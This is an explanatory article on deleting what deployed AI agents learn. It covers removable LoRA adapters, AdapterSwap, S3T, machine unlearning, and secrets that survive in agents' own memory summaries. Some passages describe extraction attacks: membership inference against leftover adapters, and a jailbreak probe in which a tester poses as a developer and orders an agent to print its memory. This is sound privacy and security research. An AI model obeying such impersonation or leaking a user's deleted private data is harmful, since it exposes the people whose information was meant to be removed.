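# Keeping what an AI agent learns in deployment in deletable adapters or memory stores instead of its base weights

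## What a deployed agent learns, where it is stored and what deleting it means

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a calendar, a mailbox or a company's files, to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. A developer trains the model on a large body of text, which produces the base weights, a set of numbers shared by everyone who uses the model. In deployment, the agent receives information that its training text did not contain, such as what a customer agreed to pay, how one office files its invoices or who is on sick leave. This deployment-acquired information makes the agent useful, but some of it is private, goes out of date or should never have reached the agent. Somebody will then want revocation, which means ending the agent's ability to recall or use that information.

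One proposal for reliably revoking what an agent learns is to leave the base weights unchanged and store everything new in separate parts that an operator can delete. These parts are external memories (notes and records kept outside the model), retrieval indexes (which software uses to find the right note), and adapters (small sets of trained weights added to the model). Whether deleting a part removes the information depends on where else the information has gone.

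Suppose a manager at a small firm tells an AI office assistant in March that the storeroom door code is 4271, so that it can let delivery drivers in. The manager also mentions that a colleague, Ruth, has multiple sclerosis, so that it can keep her Tuesday mornings free for treatment. In June the manager asks it to forget both. Once somebody changes the lock, the old code is useless and any surviving copies hardly matter. But Ruth's diagnosis stays true, and any surviving copy can still harm her, so her privacy depends on what the assistant and the systems around it still store.

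### Where the information can sit

The manager's message first reaches the context window, the text that the model reads while it composes an answer. While the message is there, the model can use it as directly as the question itself. The window is short-lived. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, points out that text drops out of the window when space runs out, with no audited erasure. It also notes that models often overlook material in the middle of a long context. An assistant that fails to mention the diagnosis may therefore still have it in its context window.

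The assistant needs an external memory to remember anything in the next session. It might write a note such as "Ruth has MS, no meetings on Tuesday mornings", which software later copies into the context window. A note like this affects an answer only when something retrieves it, and deleting it is as simple as deleting a file.

When an agent has thousands of notes, it uses a retrieval index to choose which ones to fetch. For each text, the index stores an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If the manager asks whether Ruth can chair a meeting on Tuesday, the software turns the question into an embedding, finds the nearest ones in the index and fetches the notes they point to. Removing an entry from the index only stops the software from finding the note this way. Ding and colleagues observe that a deleted document can remain in cached prompts, in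 summaries and in any weights trained on it.

Adapters and base weights are numbers that the model multiplies with its input at every step, so whatever training put into them can affect an answer without appearing in the context window. They contain no readable text, so nobody can open a weight matrix and find the line about Ruth. Ding and colleagues write that "parametric memory has no tombstone", a tombstone being the marker that a database leaves where it has deleted a record. An adapter is just as opaque as the base weights, but it is a separate file, so an operator can remove all of it.

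### How a LoRA adapter attaches and detaches

A common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced as a cheaper way to fine-tune large models. It replaces a weight matrix W₀ of the base model with

W = W₀ + BA

where W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. Training changes only A and B and leaves W₀ frozen. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter adds 131,072 parameters, less than 0.8 percent of the original. (In practice LoRA also multiplies BA by a constant.) B starts at zero, which means that the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model, and dropping BA brings that base model back.

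Adapters are small enough that keeping many of them is practical. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions then take about 354 gigabytes, including the base model, instead of 35 terabytes. A firm could keep one adapter per client, or even one per employee.

However, an operator can only delete an adapter as a whole. If a single adapter was trained on both the door code and the diagnosis, deleting either means deleting both and retraining on what should stay. Merging can make deletion harder still. To save computation, an operator can permanently add BA to W₀ and store only the sum. Hu and colleagues describe how to reverse this by subtracting BA, but the operator must have kept either BA or a clean copy of W₀. If the operator merges the adapter and then deletes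 its file, the information stays in the merged weights, and the only means of removing it may be gone.

### Exact deletion and suppression

An operator who receives the manager's request could suppress the information by instructing the assistant never to discuss Ruth's health or by filtering its replies. Exact deletion is much stronger because it leaves the system as it would have been if it had never received the information.

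Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the formal version for training data. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the items to remove) and A(D) the weights that a training procedure A produces from D. A removal procedure U is exact if

U(A(D), F) has the same distribution as A(D without F).

The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two properly conducted runs would not produce identical numbers. Giving the same answers to a finite list of test questions is not enough to meet it. An agent's notes may never have gone through a training run. For these, Xu and colleagues suggest comparing against a replay of the agent's history without the message, keeping the other inputs the same as far as possible. An assistant that had never heard of Ruth's illness would book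 her for Tuesday mornings, so one that still keeps those mornings clear has not forgotten the illness in this sense, even if it no longer mentions it.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses Spiderman to illustrate an inherent problem with suppression: a filter has to contain information about the character to block pictures of him. Similarly, a filter that keeps Ruth's diagnosis out of the assistant's replies needs the diagnosis, or something close to it. Suppression may be enough where a rule covers only what a system outputs, but it does not satisfy a rule that requires removal.

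### Why facts in the base weights are hard to remove

A fact is harder to delete once training has put it in the base weights. Nobody can look up which weights hold it, and retraining the model without it costs too much to repeat for every request. Unlearning methods instead train the model a little further to push it away from the data it should forget, called the forget set, but the effect often does not last. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles. One established method, negative preference optimization, cut the score for reproducing the articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3, but brief further training on a small part of the forget set brought it back to 41.5. With the stronger method they propose, it still rose to 26.8. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on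 harmless data can also revive forgotten text, especially when its sentences have a similar form. Compression can revive it too. Operators often save memory by storing weights at lower precision, which rounds each weight to one of a few values. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that an unlearning update vanishes when the old and new weights round to the same value. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) made progress on this problem, with a word-for-word recall score on MUSE-News of only 5.79 after 4-bit compression. But *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that most experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and judged current methods unready for requests that arrive one after another, as they would from an agent's users.

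### The argument for removable storage

Removable storage is meant to avoid this problem by keeping the information out of the base weights. Let W₀ be the base weights and m the manager's message about Ruth, which arrives after the developer has finished W₀. Let P be every record and adapter that would have been different without m, and let R be everything else the assistant holds apart from W₀. Before the request, the system is (W₀, R, P). Deleting P leaves (W₀, R).

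The base weights W₀ were complete before m arrived, so they are the same with or without it, and R is the same by definition. The assistant's answer to a question q therefore depends only on q, W₀, R and chance. No amount of clever or repeated questioning can extract from the remaining system anything that m added.

Exact deletion requires slightly more than this. Suppose P includes a staffing note that combined Ruth's treatment with other people's holidays. Without m, the note would have listed only the holidays, so the operator has to rebuild that version from the records that remain, and do the same for other mixed items. Otherwise the system is independent of m but lacks information it should have.

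An advantage of this reasoning is that it does not depend on testing the model. Tests of unlearning can mislead in both directions, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows. It examined an attack that places 100 optimized tokens, or word pieces, before each question to draw out forgotten answers. Those tokens can carry roughly 1,500 bits, and the correct answers the attack obtained amount to about 1,430 bits, so the prompt itself may have supplied them. Models also relearned forgotten material more slowly when the format of the new examples differed from that of the unlearning data, so a failed attack is weak evidence of removal. The ideal check would use a model trained from scratch without the fact, which *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) considers prohibitively expensive. With removable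 storage, the operator instead has to establish when the developer finished W₀ and which items belong to P, which good records can in principle show.

### Four premises

The argument holds only if the base weights W₀ stay unchanged and nothing writes m into them or into any other part the operator means to keep. Training the model later on its own conversations or memories, known as consolidation, breaks this assumption, and the manager who asked for the deletion may never hear of it.

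It also needs the operator to find all of P. For a removal request r, Xu and colleagues describe the required set as

Cl(r) = Seed ∪ Desc ∪ Restore

that is, the items that contain the information, everything derived from them, and anything that could bring them back, such as a snapshot. Their example is an old address that passes from a record into a profile summary and then into a cached reply. Deleting the record while the reply survives is what they call split forgetting. Finding every descendant requires lineage, a record of which memories came from which, and research has paid this side of the problem much less attention than recall. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 66 with forgetting it. Only 27 offer any way of rolling back what an agent did or stored.

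A third requirement is that no copy has left the system. The assistant may have emailed the reason for the free Tuesdays to a client, or passed it to another firm's scheduling agent. The operator can ask the recipients to delete their copies, but Xu and colleagues rightly do not count a recipient's acknowledgment as verified removal. They add that an adapter may still be recoverable after its operator withdraws it.

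Finally, the model must not have been able to supply the answer already. This is the only premise that exact deletion does not require. Deletion removes the message's effect, but revocation has to end the agent's ability to produce the fact. W₀ may contain the fact from another source, or enough related material to infer it. Bogen and colleagues describe a model retrained without one person's data that still reveals that person's health status by combining details in the prompt with what it learned from similar people.

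A model can sometimes guess a fact that has been deleted. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about invented authors and counted a question as leaked if any of several sampled answers contained the fact. A model that had never trained on the facts leaked 16.9 percent of them with one sample and 62.2 percent with 128. A model that had trained on them and then undergone negative preference optimization leaked 20.6 and 74.5 percent, so guessing could account for most of its apparent leakage. The storeroom code is fairly safe from guessing, since a model can't infer a random four-digit number and each guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right. Ruth's diagnosis is more exposed, because the assistant might infer it from a calendar full of neurology appointments, which nobody asked it to forget.

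## AdapterSwap: one removable adapter for each group of documents

An operator can only delete an adapter as a whole, so a firm that trained one on its entire archive would have to retrain on nearly all of it to remove a single sentence about Ruth's illness. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) proposed dividing the archive into groups and training a separate LoRA adapter on each. To remove a document, the operator retrains only the adapter for its group. Later systems keep this basic arrangement but change the size of the groups, in some cases down to a single document.

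### How AdapterSwap works

The operator sorts the documents by who may read them, then splits any category whose adapter would take too long to retrain. Fleshman and colleagues give the example of a hospital that keeps patient records and payroll data in different groups. If a cardiologist and a finance officer both ask what an average cardiac visit costs, the cardiologist gets an answer based on what patients paid. The finance officer gets one based on the hospital's own spending, because the system doesn't attach the adapter trained on patient records when it answers that officer.

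The operator then trains one adapter per group, all on the same frozen base model. The main experiments used rank-64 adapters on every linear layer, each trained for ten passes over its group's documents. All the adapters started from the same random values, which the team found critical for combining them later.

To answer a question, the system chooses an adapter using a selector, a small statistical model that the operator builds from sample documents held out of each group. An embedding model turns each sample into 768 numbers. Linear discriminant analysis compresses these embeddings while keeping the groups as far apart as possible, and a Gaussian mixture model then estimates how each group's embeddings are distributed. When a question arrives, the selector embeds it in the same way and ranks the adapters by how well the question fits each group's distribution. It skips any adapter the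 user isn't allowed to use and attaches the best of the others, or a combination of the best two or three.

To remove a document, the operator deletes it from its group and trains a new adapter on the remaining documents. Fleshman and colleagues say the adapter has less than 0.1 percent as many parameters as the base model. Their settings suggest a larger but still small share, since a rank-64 adapter on every linear layer of Llama-2-7B has about 160 million parameters, or 2.4 percent.

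### Removal, access control and retention in tests

The main experiments used 1,064,304 web pages from 21 sites, including NPR, Booking.com and several scientific publishers, with one adapter per site. Fleshman and colleagues repeated them on four base models with about 7 billion parameters each. They gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity on the second half. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A model that has memorized the page scores close to 1.

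| Base model | Correct adapter | Adapter the selector chose | Correct adapter blocked | Adapter retrained without the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

The last column shows that the old adapters had learned the deleted pages and their replacements had not. The deletion doesn't depend on these scores, which might have stayed low even after a deletion if the page was full of stock phrases or the base model had already learned it. Blocking an adapter raised perplexity more than retraining it did, probably because a retrained adapter still learns the content and style of the site's other pages.

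The selector ranked the correct adapter first for 69 to 81 percent of pages, depending on the model, and among its top three for 93 to 95 percent. Attaching several adapters makes it more likely that the correct one is included, but it worked badly. With Llama-2, combining the top two gave a perplexity of 19.5, which is worse than blocking the correct adapter altogether. With Gemma, the perplexity was 588. Fleshman and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixing adapters helped with questions outside every group's subject, but on this evidence a firm could not rely on AdapterSwap to combine facts from different groups.

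AdapterSwap tested retention on news articles from 2020, with one adapter per month and Falcon-7B as the base. A single adapter trained on each month in turn quickly lost the first month's articles. Retraining one adapter on all the months so far worked better, but its fixed size limited how much it could hold. AdapterSwap's score on the first month never changed, because later training did not alter that month's adapter. However, the test attached that adapter directly, so it does not show how often the selector would still choose it as more months were added.

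Retraining one adapter took up to 80 times less compute than training on the whole collection. The typical saving would be smaller, because large sites attract more deletion requests. If every page is equally likely to be requested for deletion, the affected adapter covers about 58,000 pages on average, and retraining it takes roughly 18 times less compute.

### S3T: switching off layers

While an adapter is being retrained, the operator has to run the system without it or keep using the old version, which still contains the document. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S3T, a system that can respond to a deletion request immediately. It builds on SISA, a 2021 method that divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. SISA also cuts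 each shard into slices and saves a copy of the model after training on each slice, so that retraining can resume from the last copy not trained on the deleted item.

S3T replaces these saved copies with separate layers of LoRA parameters. Suppose a shard has four slices. S3T first trains the LoRA parameters in the model's final layer on slice 1 and freezes them. It then trains those in the second-to-last layer on slices 1 and 2, those in the third-to-last on slices 1 to 3, and those in the fourth-to-last on all four. Each step can also cover several layers. A document in slice 3 can only have influenced the third and fourth sets of parameters, so setting those to zero removes its effect. This also disables what the model learned from slice 4, and a deletion in slice 1 disables all four sets.

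To limit such losses, S3T trains several copies with the slices in different orders, for example

(1, 2, 3, 4), (4, 1, 2, 3), (3, 4, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 4, 1).

After a deletion in slice 1, the last copy still has slices 2, 3 and 4. If the next request concerns slice 2, the system switches to the third copy, which still has slices 3 and 4. It retrains from scratch only when it runs out of usable copies. With m shards, L slices per shard and B copies, the expected number of requests before retraining from scratch grows in proportion to mL log(m · min(B, L)), compared with mL log m for SISA. Making more than L copies therefore does not postpone retraining any further, although it improves the odds that a good copy survives.

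With 5 shards, 32 slices and 8 copies, S3T handled 1.6 times as many requests as SISA. Over 1,000 requests on CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled images, it needed 2.8 times less deletion time than SISA and 25 times less than retraining after every request. Training in layers reduced general ability only slightly. After instruction training, Llama-2-13B scored 51.6 on the MMLU knowledge test, against 51.8 with ordinary fine-tuning, though Llama-2-7B lost 3.3 points on a test of truthfulness.

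These deletion results may not apply to an office assistant, because Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured them on image classifiers. A classifier that loses some of its training pictures of cats can usually still recognize a cat, but a client's agreed price may appear in only one slice. If the surviving copy lacks that slice, the assistant can't supply the price until somebody retrains it. Until then, S3T has removed the deleted document's influence but has not achieved exact deletion.

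### Permission groups and single documents

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a company chatbot designed around access rights. For each set of documents that share a permission, the system keeps one adapter and the documents' embeddings. It compares a question with the embeddings and, from the adapters the user may use, picks those whose documents are most similar. If it picks more than one, it merges their responses according to the similarity scores. The system needs no additional training to choose adapters, and on two datasets it matched or exceeded the best existing ways of mixing them.

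Grouping documents by permission suits access control better than deletion. Everyone in a personnel department may have access to the same thousand files, and deleting Ruth's file would then require retraining the adapter on the other 999. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes another access-control system, LOCKET, in which a secret token in the request determines which adapter the model uses. A firm might train one adapter on the full records and another on a version with the names masked. Deletion is then harder because a single record can influence several adapters, and the operator has to retrain them all.

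In 2026, Grimes, Kuo and colleagues introduced adapters that separate individual documents rather than groups, in *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*. These memory adapters confine what the model learns from each document to its own small set of parameters. An operator can instantly remove any combination of documents without retraining, or leave a document out for one question and include it for the next. An assistant could use Ruth's diagnosis when her manager plans the week but not when a colleague asks about her.

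Grimes and colleagues report strong unlearning on TOFU, a standard benchmark. TOFU contains 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each (*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, 2026). Researchers train a model on all of them, then remove 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors and check whether the model still knows the rest. The main measure of forgetting is a statistical test that compares the model's answers with those of a model trained only on the authors to be kept (*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, 2026). If the p-value is above 0.05, the two sets of answers count as indistinguishable. As with AdapterSwap, the stronger reason to trust the deletion is the separation itself, provided that no shared parameter learns from the documents.

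*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) applies a similar idea to image recognition. Its system stores a key and a short list of learned numbers for each training image. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this takes 24.41 mebibytes, or about 512 bytes per image. The system forgets an image by masking its entry so that searches can't find it. This is instantaneous, but the operator still has to erase the entry to remove it from storage.

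### How large a group should be

A smaller group leaves less to retrain after a deletion but means more adapters to store. Suppose an operator divides AdapterSwap's 1,064,304 pages equally among G adapters, and k requests arrive for randomly chosen pages. The expected share of the collection that belongs to an affected group is

1 − (1 − 1/G)ᵏ.

The table applies this to rank-64 adapters for Llama-2-7B, which take up about 320 megabytes each at 16-bit precision.

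| Adapters | Pages per adapter | Total storage | Share to retrain after 1 request | Share to retrain after 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,064,304 | 0.32 GB | 100% | 100% |
| 21 | about 50,700 | 6.7 GB | 4.8% | 91% |
| 1,000 | about 1,060 | 320 GB | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 1,064,304 | 1 | 341 TB | none | none |

With 21 adapters, a single deletion request requires little retraining. But if the operator collects 50 requests and handles them together, almost every adapter needs retraining, which removes most of the advantage. Using one adapter per page avoids retraining, but the adapters would take up about 25,000 times as much space as the base model. Lowering the rank to 8 reduces the total to about 43 terabytes, which is still a lot for a collection of web pages.

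Choosing among so many adapters also takes a lot of computation and memory. Fleshman and Van Durme (2025), in *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks*, trained one rank-8 adapter for each of 1,000 Wikipedia articles. Comparing a question with every adapter in full was already impractical at that size. Their method, LAG, first compares the question with a single vector from each adapter, then compares it in full with only the 20 best matches. For a million rank-6 adapters on one layer 4,096 numbers wide, this cuts the parameters that have to be in GPU memory from 49 billion to about 4 billion in the best case, though the disk still has to hold all 49 billion.

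Small groups also limit what the model can learn by combining documents. If one adapter is trained on a firm's invoice codes and another on its invoices, neither learns to read the invoices. This drawback did not appear in AdapterSwap's test, because completing a page requires only that page. Smaller groups tended to give better perplexity in that test. LAG partly solves the problem by keeping general skills, such as answering questions or checking facts, in separate task adapters. It trains these on examples that do not draw on the 1,000 articles, so an operator can delete an article's adapter without losing the skill. When the system chose article adapters by searching the articles' text, adding task adapters raised its average score from 62.6 to 92.2 percent of what the same model achieved with the correct adapters attached.

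An operator who can predict which documents will need to be deleted can do better than dividing them equally among adapters. A firm could keep a separate adapter for each employee's documents and delete it, with no retraining, when that person leaves. S3T also uses such predictions. If some slices are more likely than others to receive deletion requests, it chooses training orders that place them later, where disabling them does less damage.

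### What the guarantee depends on

An AdapterSwap adapter depends only on the frozen base model, its starting values and the documents in its own group, so replacing one adapter can be enough to remove what was learned from a document. This works only if no other group contains the same information. If two news sites published the same agency report, deleting it from one site's group leaves it in the other's adapter. Similarly, Ruth's diagnosis might appear in both a personnel file and a staff rota. Once somebody has identified a document to delete, AdapterSwap finds the adapter to retrain, but it does not look for other documents that contain the same fact.

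The base also has to stay the same for every adapter. If the operator merged the personnel adapter into it, every adapter trained afterwards would build on Ruth's record. When the operator retrains an adapter to remove a record, the new adapter has to start from fresh values. Starting from the old one would save time, but it would build on the adapter the operator is trying to get rid of. Fleshman and colleagues also reject AdapterFusion, an earlier method that trains an extra component to combine adapters, because it makes the adapters depend on each other and so prevents efficient removal.

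AdapterSwap also has a shared component, the selector, which contains information from the sample documents used to build it. Fleshman and colleagues describe removal as retraining only the affected adapter. If the deleted document was one of those samples, its group's adapter was never trained on it, so following this procedure would replace an adapter that didn't need replacing and leave the document's influence in the selector. The document may also have slightly changed how the selector represents the other groups, because the compression step uses samples from every group at once. Exact deletion in this case requires rebuilding the selector without the document, which takes little compute.

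When each group has thousands of samples, one document probably has little effect on the selector. AC-LoRA's stored embeddings are a more serious problem because each corresponds to particular text. Someone with access to them could embed the sentence "Ruth has multiple sclerosis" and check whether any stored embedding is unusually close to it. The operator therefore has to delete the document's embedding as well as retrain the adapter.

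LAG avoids this by computing everything its selector needs from the adapters' own weights. Deleting an adapter's file and any copy in GPU memory therefore also deletes the information used to select it. This seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. LAG reached 92.1 percent of the score it gets when given the correct adapters, almost the same as when it chose adapters by searching the original articles. But LAG's training procedure creates other copies of the articles' facts. Fleshman and Van Durme had a model rewrite each article once for each person, place or other subject it linked to, and trained the adapter on both the original and the rewrites. If an operator deletes the original but keeps the rewrites, the next adapter trained on them will learn the same facts.

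### What an undeleted adapter gives away

Retraining and switching off layers can both leave an old file behind, because the operator may keep the previous adapter as a backup or mark S3T's layers as inactive without erasing their values. An attacker can extract information from such a file.

Membership inference is a test that guesses from a model's behavior whether an item was in its training data. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, ran 15 such attacks on models with LoRA adapters, assuming that the attacker had both the adapter and the public base model. The simplest attacks rely on the fact that a model usually finds text from its training data easier to predict. The strongest ones also compare the two models. If S(x; M) is the score that model M gives a text x, the attacker calculates

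S(x; base model) − S(x; adapted model).

Comparing against the base model separates text that the adapter learned from text that is easy for any model to predict. Ran and colleagues measured attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack scores a random training item as more likely to be in the training data than a random outside item. Guessing gives 0.5. After three passes through a set of medical exam questions, the best attack on Llama-2 reached 0.775, compared with 0.689 without the base model. After ten passes, the best attacks came close to 1.0.

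AdapterSwap also trains for ten passes. Its documents and settings differ, so the same figure may not apply, but its results suggest that the attack would be easy. With Llama-2, average perplexity on the deleted pages was 1.8 with the old adapter and 11.9 with the new one. Anyone with both adapters could test a suspected page on each and get a good idea of whether it had been deleted.

An attacker has to supply the text to test, which is often easy for short facts. A colleague could try "Ruth has multiple sclerosis" and then the same sentence with other illnesses. A program could insert each of the 10,000 possible door codes into the sentence the manager used and score every version. However, the attack may fail on texts this short.

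Ran and colleagues found two defenses that reduced the risk while keeping the models useful: dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, and leaving certain layers out of the adapter. On news articles, a high dropout rate lowered the best attack's AUC by 0.154. Training only one type of layer lowered it from 0.765 to 0.585. It is less clear that either defense would suit AdapterSwap, because both make an adapter less likely to memorize individual examples, and an adapter that stores a firm's documents is supposed to remember individual details.

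An attacker who has no specific text to test can still learn something about an adapter's training data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters on 18 datasets covering medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. A simple classifier was then tested on identifying each adapter's subject, without having seen any other adapter from the same dataset. Using the model's answers to 200 neutral prompts, such as a request to describe its morning routine, the classifier was right 64 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Using statistics from the adapter's weights, it was right 42 percent of the time, but with so few datasets that result could be due to chance. The base model was small, at 0.8 billion parameters, and the subjects were broad. Still, in a firm with one adapter per employee, learning that someone's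 adapter was trained on medical text would reveal something that person may want to keep private.

Deleting a document therefore also means erasing the old adapter and its backups, which the operator can do only while it controls every copy. Ran and colleagues note that by the end of 2023 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 12,000 LoRA models, some with over 100,000 downloads a month. If an operator has published an adapter this way, retraining it removes the document from the new version but not from the copies other people already have.

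## Deleted records that survive in an agent's own summaries

An operator can read the notes in an external memory and delete them one at a time, which makes it look easier to clean than an adapter. But the agent also writes its own notes from what users tell it, and these can keep information after the original record is deleted. On the evening of the manager's message about Ruth, the office assistant might summarize the day as "Drivers need storeroom code 4271. Ruth has MS and is away on Tuesday mornings." A week later it might read that summary and add "plans the week around Ruth's treatment" to the manager's profile. In April, when a client asks for a Tuesday meeting, the assistant might send an email explaining why Ruth can't come.

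The summary, the profile entry and the email remain if the operator deletes only the original message in June. The summary and the profile entry are derived memories, and the operator can find them if the system recorded their sources. The operator can't delete the client's copy of the email.

### How often a summary keeps a secret

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how much survives this way. They built an agent that writes to an external memory after each session, storing the user's messages verbatim, a list of key personal facts, or a one-sentence summary. When a question arrives, the agent copies the one, three or six entries with the closest embeddings into its context window. The conversations came from LongMemEval, a benchmark of multi-session chat histories.

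The team planted three secrets in each of 500 histories, using sentences of the form "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". There are about 5.6 billion possible tokens, so a model has almost no chance of guessing one, and none of them was in its training data. The team then tried to extract the secrets by asking for the token (a direct probe), asking what the agent remembered about the user (an indirect probe), and posing as a developer and ordering the agent to print its memory (a jailbreak probe). They counted a secret as leaked only if the reply contained it verbatim.

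When the agent stored messages verbatim, Gemma 3 12B leaked 73 percent of the secrets and GPT-4o-mini leaked 70 percent. With key-fact summaries, these rates fell to 29 and 28 percent, while the share of ordinary questions about the user that the agents answered correctly fell by only about 5 points. Summaries reduce leaks by leaving out many of the secrets, but any secret they include exists in both the original message and the summary.

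### Deleting the original and deleting the copies

Chen and colleagues then compared five ways of responding to a request to forget. The table shows the share of secrets that the probes could still recover when the agent kept key-fact summaries.

| Deletion mode | What it changes | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Original only | Removes the secret from the original messages | 21% | 22% |
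| Original and new summary | Also rewrites the affected summaries from the cleaned messages | 0% | 0% |
| Full purge | Removes the secret from all messages and summaries, and drops any entry left empty | 0% | 0% |
| Redaction | Replaces the secret with a marker wherever it appears | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original was no better than doing nothing. The 20 percent is roughly the share of secrets that the summaries had kept, and the deletion removed essentially none of those. When the agent stored messages without summarizing them, the same deletion left nothing to recover. Every method that also rewrote, removed or redacted the summaries worked.

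The deletion test used only 50 of the histories, and zero failures in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6 percent. It also counted only verbatim copies, so it probably understates the problem for a fact like Ruth's diagnosis. With Gemma, recall of details that depend on exact wording fell from about 40 percent with the original messages to 32 percent with one-sentence summaries, while recall of facts that can be paraphrased hardly changed. A summary is therefore more likely to keep the diagnosis than a random token, and may call it "her neurological condition", which a search for "multiple sclerosis" would miss.

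A simple search can miss records because of small differences in wording. Yang (2026), in *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting*, tested thirteen memory configurations on 385 difficult deletion and update cases. Rule-based systems passed at most 5 percent of the cases in which the same identifier appeared with different capitalization, spacing or punctuation, and none of those in which a name appeared in two scripts. Having a language model decide which entries to change raised the pass rate from about 70 percent to between 93 and 94 percent on the 345 cases that did not require editing part of an entry. This cost about 17 cents for the whole test, but each case took around two seconds instead of a fraction of a second.

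### AfterDeleteBench: comparing an agent with one that never knew

*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tests deletion by running each agent twice. In the first run, the agent receives a secret, summarizes its records and then deletes the record containing the secret. In the second, it follows the same steps with a neutral message instead of the secret. If the agent can produce the secret only after the first run, the secret must have come from the deleted message.

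The main test used 200 invented profiles and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A single question of the form "What is my access code?" recovered the deleted secret in 68 percent of cases, and in 64 percent on a second set with unfamiliar names and wording. Agents that had never received the secrets produced none of them, and agents that kept no summaries produced none after deletion.

Most of the misses came from 50 profiles in which each secret was spread over several records. The model recovered 136 secrets from the other 150 profiles. The benchmark's summaries are the original records joined together, so they always contained those secrets. AfterDeleteBench therefore shows how readily a model repeats what a summary contains. The study by Chen and colleagues gives a better idea of how often an ordinary summary contains a secret.

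Another experiment removed every complete copy of the secrets and stored each one as three labeled parts (a region, a code word and a number), along with the rule for joining them. An operator searching this memory for a full secret would have found nothing to delete, yet three models reassembled the exact secret in 62 to 99 percent of cases. When the memory left out the number, none of them could produce the full secret, but they still gave the region and the code word in at least two thirds of cases.

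Saleh and colleagues also found that such a test can easily miss a leak. Mistral and Phi-3, the other two models, first appeared to recover nothing, because the team had instructed them to put the answer in one field but the scoring program read another. When the team repeated the mistake on purpose and saved the replies, both models again scored zero, although 77 of 104 replies from Mistral and 78 of 104 from Phi-3 contained the secret.

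### Why a filter on new writes cannot undo a disclosure

An agent that reads a secret in an old summary may copy it into a new note, which makes deletion harder. AfterDeleteBench includes a filter to prevent this. When the operator deletes a secret, the system saves a keyed fingerprint of it, a short code that doesn't reveal the secret. It then rejects any new entry with the same fingerprint.

With a stronger set of questions, the tester recovered 73.5 percent of the secrets whether or not the filter was on. The filter blocked every attempt to write a recovered secret back into memory, but in a new session the agent still produced the secret for 68 percent of the profiles because the old summary remained.

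The filter fails because it acts too late. If a colleague asks about Ruth, the assistant reads the old summary and answers, and the filter checks only what the assistant tries to store afterwards. Blocking that entry leaves the old summary in place, and the colleague has already seen the answer. This filter also compares exact text, so a reworded version would get past it. It can still be useful as a second safeguard. In one test, of the 76 secrets Qwen had already revealed, it repeated 64 in a new session when it had written nothing back to memory and all 76 when it had. The effect on the other two models was small and inconsistent.

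By contrast, nobody recovered any secret after the operator removed every summary made from the deleted record and rebuilt those summaries from the remaining records. This was an ideal case, since the benchmark kept a complete log of which messages each summary came from.

### What happens when users ask to forget

In these experiments the researchers chose which record to delete. Most users tell the assistant to forget something, and the request may never reach the memory. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 135 such requests to six memory systems running on up to three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. A language model judged the replies by meaning, so a paraphrase counted as a leak.

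No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 percent). This standard is demanding, because a system also has to resist several kinds of attack, learn similar new facts and answer questions about unrelated ones. But the systems also did badly when simply asked for the fact directly, withholding it only 7 to 41 percent of the time. LangMem, one of the better systems at forgetting, deleted so much when running on GPT-5.6 Luna that it correctly answered only 20 percent of the questions about unrelated facts.

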